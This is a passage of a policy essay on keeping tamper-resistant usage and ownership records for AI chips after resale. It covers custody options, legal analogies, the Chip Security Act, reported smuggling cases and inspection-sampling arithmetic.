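OpenTitan also gives each new owner a higher number than the last, so a chip would carry a rough count of its ownership periods. Including a digest of the previous owner's record in the key that protects the current owner's record would form a chain much like the seals above, but the specification still lists this idea as "under consideration". The chip also creates a new owner identity at each transfer, but a new identity doesn't prove a sale, because certain changes to the owner's startup software also create one, as OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* explains.

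Ownership transfer protocols are meant to give the new owner a clean device, which conflicts with preserving its usage history. A usage log in OpenTitan's owner memory would disappear at the first sale. To survive, it would have to be in memory reserved for the manufacturer, which owners can't write to.

FIDO's standard preserves even less of a device's ownership history. Each device is transferred with an ownership voucher, a chain of public keys in which each owner signs the next owner's key. The voucher contains no company names, and owners may change keys periodically to make the chain harder to follow. Once a buyer takes control, the device gets a new identifier and discards the old one, and any voucher for a later resale starts from the buyer's own key. Only the key the device uses to prove its identity stays the same, so a registry would have to track chips by that key. FIDO Alliance's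 *FIDO Device Onboard* (2022), a set of privacy guidelines, discourages adding extra information to the voucher and notes that a factory reset, where a device supports one, cancels all outstanding vouchers.

The data-center industry wants as little contact as possible between a chip's old and new owners. *Device Ownership Transfer*, from the open-hardware consortium CHIPS Alliance, argues that the previous and new owners of a refurbished server should not have to "handshake". Hillier and Zhang of Nvidia take the same approach in a specification for the Open Compute Project, through which companies share data-center designs. The seller returns the chip to a neutral state in which it trusts only the manufacturer's keys, and the next owner then claims it. They dropped direct authorization between owners because it was too cumbersome for very large fleets.

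This conflicts only slightly with a rule that both sides must confirm a sale. Each side could report to the registry without contacting the other, and the seller could remain the registered owner until the registry received the buyer's confirmation. Sellers would then have a reason to press slow buyers to confirm.

Two other features of Hillier and Zhang's specification matter more for a log. Because owners sometimes lose their keys, the manufacturer can clear them during a repair without the owner's permission, although it may let owners switch this off. A chip can then return to its neutral state without anyone making a closing statement. Each transfer also resets the oldest firmware version the chip will accept to the manufacturer's baseline. If the seller had blocked an old version because its logging was easy to fool, the buyer could reinstall it unless the manufacturer had raised the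 baseline.

### What the buyer may see

A buyer wants to know how heavily a chip has been used. HOBI notes that the condition grade affects the price of a retired H100. Total hours, memory errors and peak temperature would help the buyer judge a chip's condition, but the counters on current chips are too easy to reset to be reliable.

The seller has good reason to withhold the rest. If the buyer of the example fleet could see each chip's daily load, the records would show 10,000 chips running at full load together for 92 days in spring 2027, or about 22 million chip-hours. At the H100 speeds in Shavit's examples, that is roughly 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The buyer, who might well be a competitor, would learn when the seller trained its model and about how much computing it took.

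Lifetime totals reveal far less than the detailed entries. If a chip was busy 70 percent of the time from January 2027 to January 2031, its counter would show about 24,500 hours at the sale, but the buyer couldn't tell from that total what the chip was doing in the spring of 2027. The firmware could keep such totals in counters that only go up, and show them to any owner. The detailed entries would stay encrypted, and an owner would see only their hash, r<sub>n</sub>.

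The totals also protect the buyer. If the same chip shows 54,500 hours when it is scrapped, the buyer has to account for 30,000 of them and the seller for the other 24,500.

An inspector investigating the 2027 run would still need to open some of the sealed entries, and a hash tree lets them open one without the others. The firmware hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains, which becomes r<sub>n</sub>. To prove that an entry from April 2027 is genuine, whoever keeps the sealed entries provides that entry and the few hashes needed to recompute r<sub>n</sub>. For a log of 146 entries, at most eight hashes are needed. The firmware must also mix a secret random number into each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, a buyer who obtained the hash of an entry such as "load 97 percent" could find the original by trying every possible value.

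A chip's total hours of use reveal more when the ownership period is short. Over four years, busy and idle periods average out and the total reveals little, but a chip sold after six months with 4,300 hours on it was busy almost the whole time. A buyer who received thousands of chips like it could guess that they had all been on one large job. Rounding the totals to the nearest thousand hours would hide little in that case. The seller might do better to show the buyer only a condition grade from an independent tester and send the exact total to the registry.

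## Who keeps the records after a sale

After a fleet of AI chips is sold, the seller, the buyer, a registry or the chips' manufacturer could keep the seller's usage records. No law in force assigns this job, but US rules on exports, aircraft, guns and medical implants each assign it differently for other kinds of records.

Choosing a custodian is harder because three things may each need a different one: the small hashes and totals, the huge and secret supporting files, and the key that decrypts the detailed log entries. If the seller encrypts the log to keep the buyer from reading it and then loses the key, the buyer will have a log that nobody can open.

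### The seller keeps its own records

The company that used the chips understands its records better than anyone else and already has them on its disks. Leaving them there transfers no trade secrets and requires no new institution. It also leaves the company that did the training responsible for explaining what the chips did, since the buyer of the example fleet can't account for their use in spring 2027 and has no reason to try.

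Part 762 of the US Export Administration Regulations requires each party to an export to keep its own records of the transaction. Each party must generally keep them for five years from the latest of several events, including the export itself and any re-export the party knows of.

Since November 19, 2026, exporters of AI chips have also had to find out more about who will use them. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, requires exporters and overseas data centers to check their customers for any ownership or control by people or companies in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also amends part 762 and requires a license for chips going to an overseas data center that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies.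 Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, gives the limit as 12 million points of processing performance. If that figure uses the normal scale in US export rules, on which an H100 scores about 15,800, the limit is about 760 H100s.

A data center the size of the example fleet will therefore need a file on each large customer and that customer's owners. These files are the closest thing to a usage record that US law now requires for AI chips. They identify the customer but not the model it trained, and they cover whole accounts rather than individual chips.

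The main weakness of leaving records with the seller is that the company with the most to hide controls the evidence. The seller also earns nothing from the chips after the sale, so storing their records only costs it money. A regulator can fine a company for losing records, but only while the company exists and has money. An inspector who starts from a chip with several past owners would have to track down every one of them.

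### The records go to the buyer with the chip

American aircraft owners have to keep two sets of maintenance records under 14 CFR 91.417. One shows the aircraft's present condition, such as the total hours on the airframe and engines, the status of parts with a limited life, and the time since the last overhaul. The other shows what a mechanic did on each job, the date, and who approved the aircraft to fly again. The owner can discard the record of a job after a year, or once later work has repeated or replaced it, but must keep the condition records and pass them on when selling the aircraft.

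The next rule, 14 CFR 91.419, requires the seller to hand over both sets of records at the time of sale, except that the buyer may let the seller keep physical custody of the job records. The buyer must still produce those records when the Federal Aviation Administration or the National Transportation Safety Board asks, and so bears the risk that the seller will lose them.

Aircraft buyers want these records because they need them to fly the aircraft legally and to resell it. Chip buyers have reason to want only some of the records. Lifetime hours and error counts help them judge what a used chip is worth, so a rule requiring sellers to pass these on with the chip would need little enforcement. But buyers have no use for the detailed log, which is evidence about the seller's conduct, and sellers won't want competitors to have it.

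Regulators could still copy the part of the aircraft rule that makes the buyer answerable for the records. If the buyer of the example fleet had to produce the seller's log entries on request, wherever they were kept, it would insist on getting an encrypted copy at the sale. The log is small enough to store easily. The buyer would also want someone other than the seller to hold a copy of the decryption key, and a registry could hold that key without holding the log.

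The supporting files don't fit this rule, because they belong to a training run and not to a chip. Suppose the first owner sells its fleet in 20 lots of 500 chips. At Shavit's logging rate, each lot carries about 4,600 hashes from the 2027 run, which is plenty for an inspector to sample. But the run has only one training transcript, so all 20 buyers would need a copy of it. The seller would refuse to give them one, because the transcript contains its most valuable secrets.

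### A registry holds them

A public registry can outlast the companies it covers, and it gives inspectors one place to ask for records. A government can also wait to take custody of records until a company closes, as the United States does with gun sales. Licensed gun dealers keep their own sales records while they are in business and must answer a federal tracing request within 24 hours. Under 18 U.S.C. 923(g)(4), if another licensed dealer takes over the business, the records go to that dealer. If the business closes for good, it must deliver its records within 30 days to an out-of-business records center run by the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, whose National Tracing Center uses them to trace guns found at crime scenes.

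This arrangement would let a solvent AI company keep its secrets, and the government would become custodian of the records only when nobody else was left to keep them.

Gun law also shows how much opposition a permanent central list can meet. Another section of the same statute, 18 U.S.C. 926(a), bars federal regulations from creating any system to register firearms, their owners or their sales. Congress let the government hold the records of dealers that have closed, but not a current list of gun owners. Chip owners are mostly companies, so their privacy argument against a registry would be weaker, but they could object that it exposes trade secrets, at least if it held more than hashes.

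In 2023, CNAS proposed a live central registry of chips, arguing that the Bureau of Industry and Security had no reliable way of knowing where exported chips were supposed to be. Owners would report to the registry whenever they resold, destroyed or lost a chip. The Bureau would collect the data as a condition of export licenses that it would normally grant, much as it already does for certain high-performance computers. If another firm housed the chips, the registered owner would have to arrange access.

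If a chip failed an inspection or its owner couldn't produce it, the Bureau could investigate the owner and "any of the chip's previous owners". The registry would therefore have to keep old entries when it added new ones. CNAS estimated that a pilot would cost less than $1 million, and that a full program that could inspect 30,000 chips a year would cost about $11 million a year, including $9.9 million for 33 staff. By comparison, keeping the names of former owners and one seal per chip for each ownership period would cost almost nothing. CNAS did not propose keeping the seals, a step that would turn an ownership record into a partial usage record.

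Commerce now collects some of this information. The November rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, but excludes customers headquartered in the United States. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the exclusion depends on a report from whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips. A second-hand seller in Singapore might therefore have to report a sale, but only if it wanted to use the exclusion.

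Other governments have no reason to trust a national registry. China would not give a US agency a list of its chips, and many American allies would object too. An international body might be more acceptable, but nobody has set one up. A breach of a registry would also expose every registered company at once, which is a good reason to keep only seals and ownership dates in it and store the supporting files elsewhere.

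### What the Chip Security Act would record

The Chip Security Act is the chip-tracking proposal closest to becoming law. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) endorses it as a way to detect chips going to unauthorized countries and users. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who also backs it, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version of the bill as an amendment to the House's annual defense bill in June 2026. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department 210 days to report on possible security mechanisms and a year to issue a final rule. Every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred abroad would then need some mechanism for checking whether it had gone to a forbidden destination. Covered chips are advanced chips designed or marketed for data centers.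 One option is for a trusted company to attest regularly that all its chips are accounted for.

Under the enforcement powers, Commerce "may" keep a record of covered chips, including each one's location and "current end-user". It may also require anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or exporting a chip for use abroad to supply the necessary information. The list doesn't name buyers, although a broad reading of "sale" might include them. Whether buyers are covered matters because only a buyer can prove that it has received a chip.

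The word "current" is a problem for anyone investigating an old training run. If Commerce stored only the present end-user, it would overwrite the first owner's name in January 2031. Huizenga's text neither requires nor forbids Commerce to keep the old entry. It also sets no retention period and doesn't call for usage data. The closest provision is in a later series of annual assessments, where Commerce may develop practices for tracing "materials and data across the product lifecycle".

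One advantage of recording the end-user instead of the owner is that the record could name an AI company that runs chips owned by a leasing company. Export law also counts a change of end-user within the same foreign country as a transfer, even when ownership doesn't change. The end of a lease abroad could therefore prompt an update that wouldn't appear in a list of owners.

Under one clause, Commerce has no duty to apply the amendment's requirements to chips inside the United States, but it isn't prohibited from doing so. Commerce could include domestic chips in its record, but it could demand information only about exported chips, so in practice it could do little more than list the domestic chips it happened to know about.

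For the example fleet, the result depends on geography:

| First owner in | Buyer in | What Commerce's record would probably show in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | United States | Nothing |
| United States | Another country | The buyer, from January 2031 |
| Another country | Another country | The buyer, and the first owner too if Commerce kept old entries |

A company can attest that it has all its chips only while it controls them, so the seller's attestations would end with the sale. A buyer abroad would need its own mechanism.

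The public would see little of this information because Huizenga's amendment applies existing export law's confidentiality provisions to the whole program. Confidentiality would reassure companies, but a second-hand buyer couldn't look up a chip before paying for it unless Commerce offered a separate way to check. The OHGOOD proposal would instead make its registry public by default.

The House passed its defense bill on July 22 (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). In the Senate, the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures went into a package of amendments to the defense bill, as Senator Banks's office had expected a week earlier (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). In August, Chalfant reported that the White House and the technology industry opposed all three measures (*Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*, 2026).

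By December the opposition had weakened considerably. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on December 3. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, after House and Senate leaders had agreed to include them. As of December 4 Congress had not released the final text, which could differ from the June amendment. Adding one sentence that requires Commerce to keep former end-users on file would make the record far more useful for examining old training runs.

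### The manufacturer or another outside party holds them

The US Food and Drug Administration requires makers of certain implants and life-supporting devices to track each one to the patient (21 CFR part 821). Hospitals and distributors send tracking information to the maker. A maker that goes out of business must give the agency a complete set of its tracking records. If another company acquires the right to make or distribute the device, that company takes over the tracking.

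Chip manufacturers are well placed to keep the records after a sale. There are only a few of them, they know the serial number of every chip they have sold, and they can vouch for the public keys that verify a chip's signatures. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service already receives data on how busy customers' chips are.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require its Fleet Intelligence service at neoclouds, companies that buy AI chips mainly to rent them out, outside the United States. The service will let neoclouds verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, and Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs so far. In Southeast Asia, cloud providers have to join a monitoring program before they can become official partners, according to Tom's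 Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

Faisal, citing The Information, reports that Nvidia also requires neoclouds to list their customers, and the capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips to the neoclouds. Nvidia has not published these terms and declined to comment on them. If it kept the lists with the Fleet Intelligence data, it could estimate who was using a rented cluster and how heavily. But the lists show what a neocloud expected before the chips arrived, not who used a given chip in a given month.

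Resale weakens this kind of monitoring. Nvidia can impose terms on a neocloud because the neocloud wants more new chips. A company that buys eight-year-old chips from a dealer may want nothing from Nvidia, and Fleet Intelligence depends on the owner running a program on the host computer. Nvidia's description of the requirement gives no retention period and doesn't mention what happens to the data when a customer sells its chips.

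A manufacturer would also have a conflict of interest in keeping the records. Nvidia earns its money from the companies it would be monitoring, and it could lose sales if it found that a large customer had broken the rules. Google designs its own TPUs and trains its models on them, so the manufacturer, the owner and the custodian of the records for those chips would be the same company.

An independent records company would avoid that conflict. American stockbrokers can use one under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4. The company has to file a written undertaking with the Commission, in which it generally agrees to let examiners inspect the broker's records. A similar undertaking for chips could let an inspector go to the records company without the owner's cooperation. Someone would still have to pay the records company, possibly for many years after the owner had sold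 the chips.

### Objections from the industry

The chip industry has mostly complained about location tracking and licensing. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, replied that Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could do it. Newsroom America reports that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation. Nvidia's later decision to require Fleet Intelligence supports Foster on whether chips can report their location, but it doesn't settle whether a determined smuggler could fake the report.

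Huizenga's amendment also partly answers the objection. It limits the first rule to techniques that are feasible on the day the law takes effect, and it accepts audits and attestations in place of location signals. Commerce would not have to require kill switches or hardware changes, and it could waive the requirements if they burdened American competitiveness too heavily and other conditions were met. These concessions make the bill easier to comply with, but without required hardware changes it would be a poor basis for the tamper-resistant logs that Shavit describes.

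Companies that sell servers worry more about delay. Martin (*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026) interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin said that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance", and that the new license rules risked vilifying a whole region. But he supported extra safeguards, and said his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval.

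His answer suggests that companies will accept monitoring in exchange for faster access to chips. It's less clear that they would accept a duty to keep records for a decade after selling the chips, when there is nothing left to offer them in return. A custody rule would therefore need to require most of the records to be handed over at the time of the sale, when both parties still need the registry's approval or a clean title.

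A detailed usage log reveals a company's training history, so companies would also have good reason to fight any rule that put readable logs in a government database. They would have a weaker case against a government holding only a 32-byte seal.

### If the first owner goes bankrupt

Suppose the first owner of the example fleet goes bankrupt in 2032, a year after selling the chips. In 2035 an inspector suspects that a dangerous model in circulation came from the 2027 run and wants to know who trained it and with how much computing power.

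A bankruptcy trustee's job is to raise money for the creditors. The finished model might be worth a lot, so the trustee would try to sell it. Old checkpoints and logs would be worth little and cost money to store. US bankruptcy law, at 11 U.S.C. 554, allows a trustee to abandon property that is burdensome or of little value to the estate. If the files were in rented cloud storage, the provider might delete them when the payments stopped.

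At least two laws provide for records whose keeper goes bankrupt, though neither covers a chip's usage log. In the United States, under 11 U.S.C. 351, a trustee who can't afford to store a bankrupt hospital's patient records must advertise them for a year and try to contact the patients. The trustee must then ask federal agencies to take any unclaimed records. No agency has to accept them, and if none does, the trustee must destroy them. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep their technical documentation for ten years. Each member state must decide how the documentation will stay available to the authorities if the provider goes bankrupt before then.

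Each custody rule would leave the inspector with something different in 2035:

| Custodian | Who could answer | What they could show |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | Nobody, unless the trustee passed the records on | Nothing from the seller's files |
| Buyer | The buyer of 2031 | The sealed log entries from spring 2027, readable only if someone saved the key |
| Registry that keeps past owners and seals | Registry staff | Who owned each chip in spring 2027, and whether its log has changed since the sale |
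| Commerce, under the June amendment | Commerce staff | Where the exported chips are and who has them now |
| Manufacturer | The manufacturer | How busy the chips were, if the first owner ran the monitoring service and the data survived |

If 5 percent of the chips failed each year and nobody scrapped working ones, about 6,600 of the 10,000 would be left in January 2035, holding a total of about 61,000 hashes from the run. But the hashes don't include a company's name, and the files that would connect them to a model were on the seller's disks. The inspector could identify the first owner from the registry and still be unable to prove that it had trained this model.

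Giving the records to more than one custodian would help. If a fraction q of custodians disappears each year, and n of them hold copies for t years, the chance that at least one copy survives is:

1 − (1 − (1 − q)<sup>t</sup>)<sup>n</sup>

If a custodian has a 5 percent chance of failing each year, a figure chosen only for illustration, it has a 66 percent chance of lasting the eight years from 2027 to 2035. With two custodians, the chance that at least one lasts rises to 89 percent. This calculation assumes that they fail independently, which is doubtful for two AI companies. A slump in the market could bankrupt the seller and the buyer in the same year, so a company and a public registry make a safer pair.

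The gun dealers' deadline of 30 days after closing would often be too late for an AI company, because a firm in trouble may stop paying for storage months before it shuts down. The seals and a copy of the decryption key should go to the registry at the time of sale, which in this example is January 2031, when the first owner was still solvent. Its bankruptcy a year later would then put only the supporting files at risk.

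Those files should go to the company that buys the model from the trustee, not the one that buys the used hardware. The model's buyer is the nearest equivalent to whoever takes over a gun dealer's business and receives its records. It will have the final weights anyway, and it may want the training data and settings to develop the model further. A court could make the sale conditional on the buyer also taking the training transcript and the duty to produce it. If nobody bought the model, the transcript would need a public custodian and money for storage. Regulators could collect that money in advance, as they do from American landfill operators, who must show that they can pay for decades of care after a site closes.

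## Sales that are never reported

When an owner sells an AI chip without reporting it, the ownership record still names the seller while the chip logs the buyer's work. An inspector who compares the two will hold the seller responsible for what the buyer did.

### Lawful, careless and illegal sales

Some unreported sales are legal, including part of the grey market, which is trade outside a manufacturer's authorized channels. A dealer in Texas who sells used A100s to a company in Ohio has no registry to notify. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China. The parties to a legal sale have little reason to hide it, so an inspector can often fill in the missing record by asking for the invoice.

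Even if a law required reports, some owners would forget, report late or mistype a serial number. The buyer or seller could correct the record in a few minutes. Smuggling does more damage because the documents are deliberately false and neither party wants to correct them.

Whether a sale is legal can depend on its date. In April 2024 Reuters found that Chinese organizations had bought restricted Nvidia chips from local resellers, inside servers made by Gigabyte, Dell and Super Micro. According to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026), Reuters couldn't establish whether the resellers had acquired the servers before the United States tightened its rules in November 2023. A dated ownership record would have shown when the resellers acquired them.

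Export records can also miss a chip's first sale, because that sale may be domestic. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identifies at least two California customers of Nvidia with Chinese owners. Some such companies then leased or sold chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). An export record for those chips could begin only with this second transfer.

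### Estimates of smuggling

The available estimates cover chips smuggled to China and leave out careless or lawful resale. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The central estimate for the number of actual chips is about 466,000. The smuggled computing power would be roughly a third of China's total and 3 percent of the world's.

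Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. The first starts with alleged diversions in court papers and news reports, discounts them for errors, and scales them up to account for undetected cases, which gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplies the number of vendors in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells, which gives a median of about 700,000. Both use some of the same cases, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

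The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI assumes it is between 10 and 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The total number of smuggled chips would be ten times the known number if the share is 10 percent, but only 1.25 times if it is 80 percent.

Epoch AI separately counted alleged diversions and reached a total of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that. One is a US prosecution involving $2.5 billion in servers made by Super Micro, which Epoch AI counts as 141,000. However, prosecutors specify only $510 million of those servers as having gone to China in one short period. Counting only that part would reduce the total to about 170,000.

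The other large case is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's checks found about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 or so as 111,000 H100-equivalents. The gap between the two counts can't show whether Megaspeed smuggled the chips, sold them lawfully or stored them elsewhere. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census of the chips the company has today can't show how the others have been used.

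Earlier estimates were lower but overlap with Epoch AI's range. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) put the total for 2024 at around 140,000 chips, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together.

Researchers who count only documented chips find very few. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the Washington research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, under contracts dated July 1, 2025, to January 15, 2026 (dates from C4ADS, *AI Chips Fact Sheet*, 2026). Kondi also identified 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia from 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million. If the shipped chips had the same average price as the universities' chips, the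 two findings cover about 500 chips, or roughly one for every thousand chips in Epoch AI's central estimate. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the total, since they include only chips that the documents name.

### What the paperwork showed

In the Super Micro case, the false records were consistent with each other. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and the paperwork named that company as the end user. Prosecutors allege that a massive quantity of the servers was then sent to China.

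EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the manufacturer's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that these were not the real servers, which had already left. One defendant pleaded guilty to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). A co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant is still at large.

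If the allegations are true, an auditor who compared the purchase documents with the inspection report would have found nothing wrong. Checking a signature from each chip would have been a much stronger test than counting machines, but it requires powering up the servers, which makes the inspection slower and more expensive.

A prosecution in Los Angeles shows a simpler gap, in which the shipping papers covered only the first leg of the journey. The papers named Malaysia or Singapore and looked valid when the goods left the United States, according to EconoTimes, and neither destination required a license at the time.

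Records made for other purposes sometimes contain accurate information about chips. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a company had pledged a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data center as security for a loan of about $14 million (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*). The loan filing included the rack's serial number, which reporters looked up in a public warranty database and traced to the manufacturer, Gigabyte (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Found in a Shanghai Data Center*).

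Gigabyte then traced the serial number to a shipment it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. It said it did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai. Investigators therefore know where the equipment started and where it ended up, but not how many owners it had in between or what any of them ran on the chips. The bank's filing was accurate because a lender has to be able to identify its collateral, whether or not the borrower obtained it legally.

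### What survives an unreported sale

Suppose the company that bought the example fleet in January 2031 sells 1,000 of the chips in January 2033 without reporting the sale, and an inspector comes across them in January 2035. Suppose also that the chips have tamper-resistant logs and that a registry received readings at the 2031 sale.

The records up to 2031 are intact, so the registry can identify the first owner and check the earlier log entries against its copy of each seal. An unreported sale in 2033 therefore does little harm to an investigation of the 2027 training run. It does harm investigations of what the chips did after January 2033, because the registry still lists the 2031 buyer as the owner.

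The manufacturer's sales data also survive, because neither party to the later sale controls them. They include each chip's serial number, first customer and shipment date. Comparing them with the registry can reveal chips that were never registered.

The chip stores its total hours of use. Suppose the total was 24,500 hours in January 2031 and is 52,000 when the inspector reads it, a difference of 27,500 hours. The 2031 buyer had the chip for only two years, or 17,544 hours, so one or more later holders must have used it for at least 9,956 hours. This calculation depends on knowing the date of the unreported sale, and the seller may lie about it.

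In the version of Shavit's design that sends each hash to an inspectors' server, a sold chip would keep sending signed hashes if it stayed connected. It would still be registered to the seller, so inspectors would ask the seller for the matching weights. That would give the seller a strong reason to correct the registry.

Much less of the usage record would survive with present-day chips. An H100's usage counters are unreliable, so an inspector would have little more than a serial number. If the chips were in a country that admitted no foreign inspectors, even a perfect log would be inaccessible, and the only records available would be copies made before the last reported sale.

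### The used Seagate hard drives

In January 2025 the German publication Heise reported that sellers were passing off used Seagate hard drives as new. TweakTown's *Global hardware scam* reports more than 200 cases worldwide, many involving drives with 15,000 to 50,000 hours of earlier use. That is 1.7 to 5.7 years of continuous running. Seagate denied involvement and started an investigation.

TechSpot reports that some retailers sold used Seagate hard drives without knowing they were used. Hofer (2025), in *How to check the operating time of your Seagate HDD*, explains to customers of the retailer Galaxus that someone had reset the drives' SMART log, a standard log that includes hours of operation. Seagate's drives also keep a second log, called FARM, for reliability data, which still showed the true hours. Buyers could read it with free software, according to TechSpot.

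The case supports keeping a usage total outside the well-known counter. It also shows the value of letting buyers check for themselves, since they didn't need the retailers or a regulator to vouch for the drives.

A chip registry would need a stronger safeguard than the second log, though. That log worked because whoever reset the first one had left it alone. Khullar later reported that the scammers had found ways to alter reliability metrics too. A log that depends on being overlooked stops working once people hear about it. The seals described earlier would avoid this weakness because they don't depend on secrecy.

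The comparison also covers only one part of a usage record, the hours of use. The hours recorded on a drive didn't show who had owned it before or what that owner had stored on it. Sellers of used drives want to hide wear, whereas a chip smuggler mainly wants to hide who has the chip and where it is. A buyer in Shanghai who knows the chips are second-hand may not care about the hours.

### How many chips inspectors need to check

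Inspectors can find out whether many chips are missing without checking most of them. CNAS worked out the number of random inspections in its 2023 proposal for a chip registry:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

Here S is the number of chips in the registry, N is the number missing, p is the desired chance of finding at least one missing chip, and n is the number of inspections. With 1 million chips and 10,000 missing, each inspection has a 1 percent chance of finding a missing chip. The chance that n inspections find none is 0.99<sup>n</sup>, which falls to about 10 percent at n = 229, so 229 inspections give about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. Doing this every six months takes about 460 inspections a year.

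The required number of inspections depends on the share of chips that are missing and barely on the size of the registry. If 3 percent were missing, 76 inspections would be enough. CNAS chose the figure of 10,000 missing chips because a leading training run needs thousands of chips, and the program doesn't need to catch someone who diverts a few dozen.

The formula assumes that inspectors always recognize a missing chip when they draw one. If they recognize it with probability d, the fraction N/S becomes dN/S. At d = 0.5, the number of inspections doubles to about 459. If owners can fool every inspection, as prosecutors say the defendants tried to do in the Super Micro case, d is zero and no number of inspections is enough. Reliable signature checks would be a better use of money than a larger sample of unreliable ones.

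Inspectors also can't pick a chip for inspection if it was never in the registry. Starting the registry from manufacturers' sales lists would solve this for new chips where the manufacturers cooperate.

### The cost of out-of-date entries

Careless record-keeping makes the same test much less useful. Suppose 1 percent of the registry's entries are out of date because honest owners sold their chips and forgot to report the sales. When inspectors draw one of these entries, the registered owner can't produce the chip, just as if it had been smuggled. In 229 inspections, this will happen about twice.

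If 10,000 chips are missing, the same inspections will also find about two of them, so half the alarms will be false. Even with no smuggling, innocent errors would give a 90 percent chance of at least one alarm, so an alarm by itself is no longer evidence of smuggling.

| Entries innocently out of date | False alarms in 229 inspections | Chance of at least one false alarm | False share of all alarms if 10,000 chips are missing |
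|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 20% | 9% |
| 1% | 2.3 | 90% | 50% |
| 5% | 11.5 | Nearly 100% | 83% |

Inspectors could try to tell smuggling from carelessness by counting alarms. They would need roughly 950 inspections to distinguish a registry with 1 percent careless errors from one that also has 10,000 missing chips, with a 10 percent chance of mistaking either for the other. They would also have to know the rate of careless errors in advance.

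Investigating each alarm would be cheaper. An honest seller can name its buyer, and the buyer can have the chip sign a random number. This takes little work for two or three alarms. CNAS expected about 5,000 inspections a year once the number of exported chips reached 10 million, and a 1 percent error rate would produce about 50 false alarms among them. Some would harm the owner, because under the CNAS proposal the Bureau of Industry and Security could respond with an order temporarily cutting the company off from exports.

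A registry can easily reach an error rate of 1 percent. If a fifth of all chips changed hands each year and owners failed to report one sale in 20, 1 percent of entries would become wrong each year. Without corrections, close to 5 percent would be wrong after five years. Even if owners reported every sale on time, a seven-day deadline could leave about 0.4 percent of entries out of date at any moment, enough to cause nearly one false alarm in 229 inspections. Inspectors could avoid most of these by waiting a week before treating a missing chip as suspicious.

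### Buyers of chips with missing history

A company can innocently buy a chip with a gap in its history. In 2025, CNAS proposed requiring owners to report exports, re-exports and ownership transfers to the Bureau. That would make gaps rarer, but a buyer who discovers one would still need to know what to do. The duties suggested here are inferences from the registry and log designs already described.

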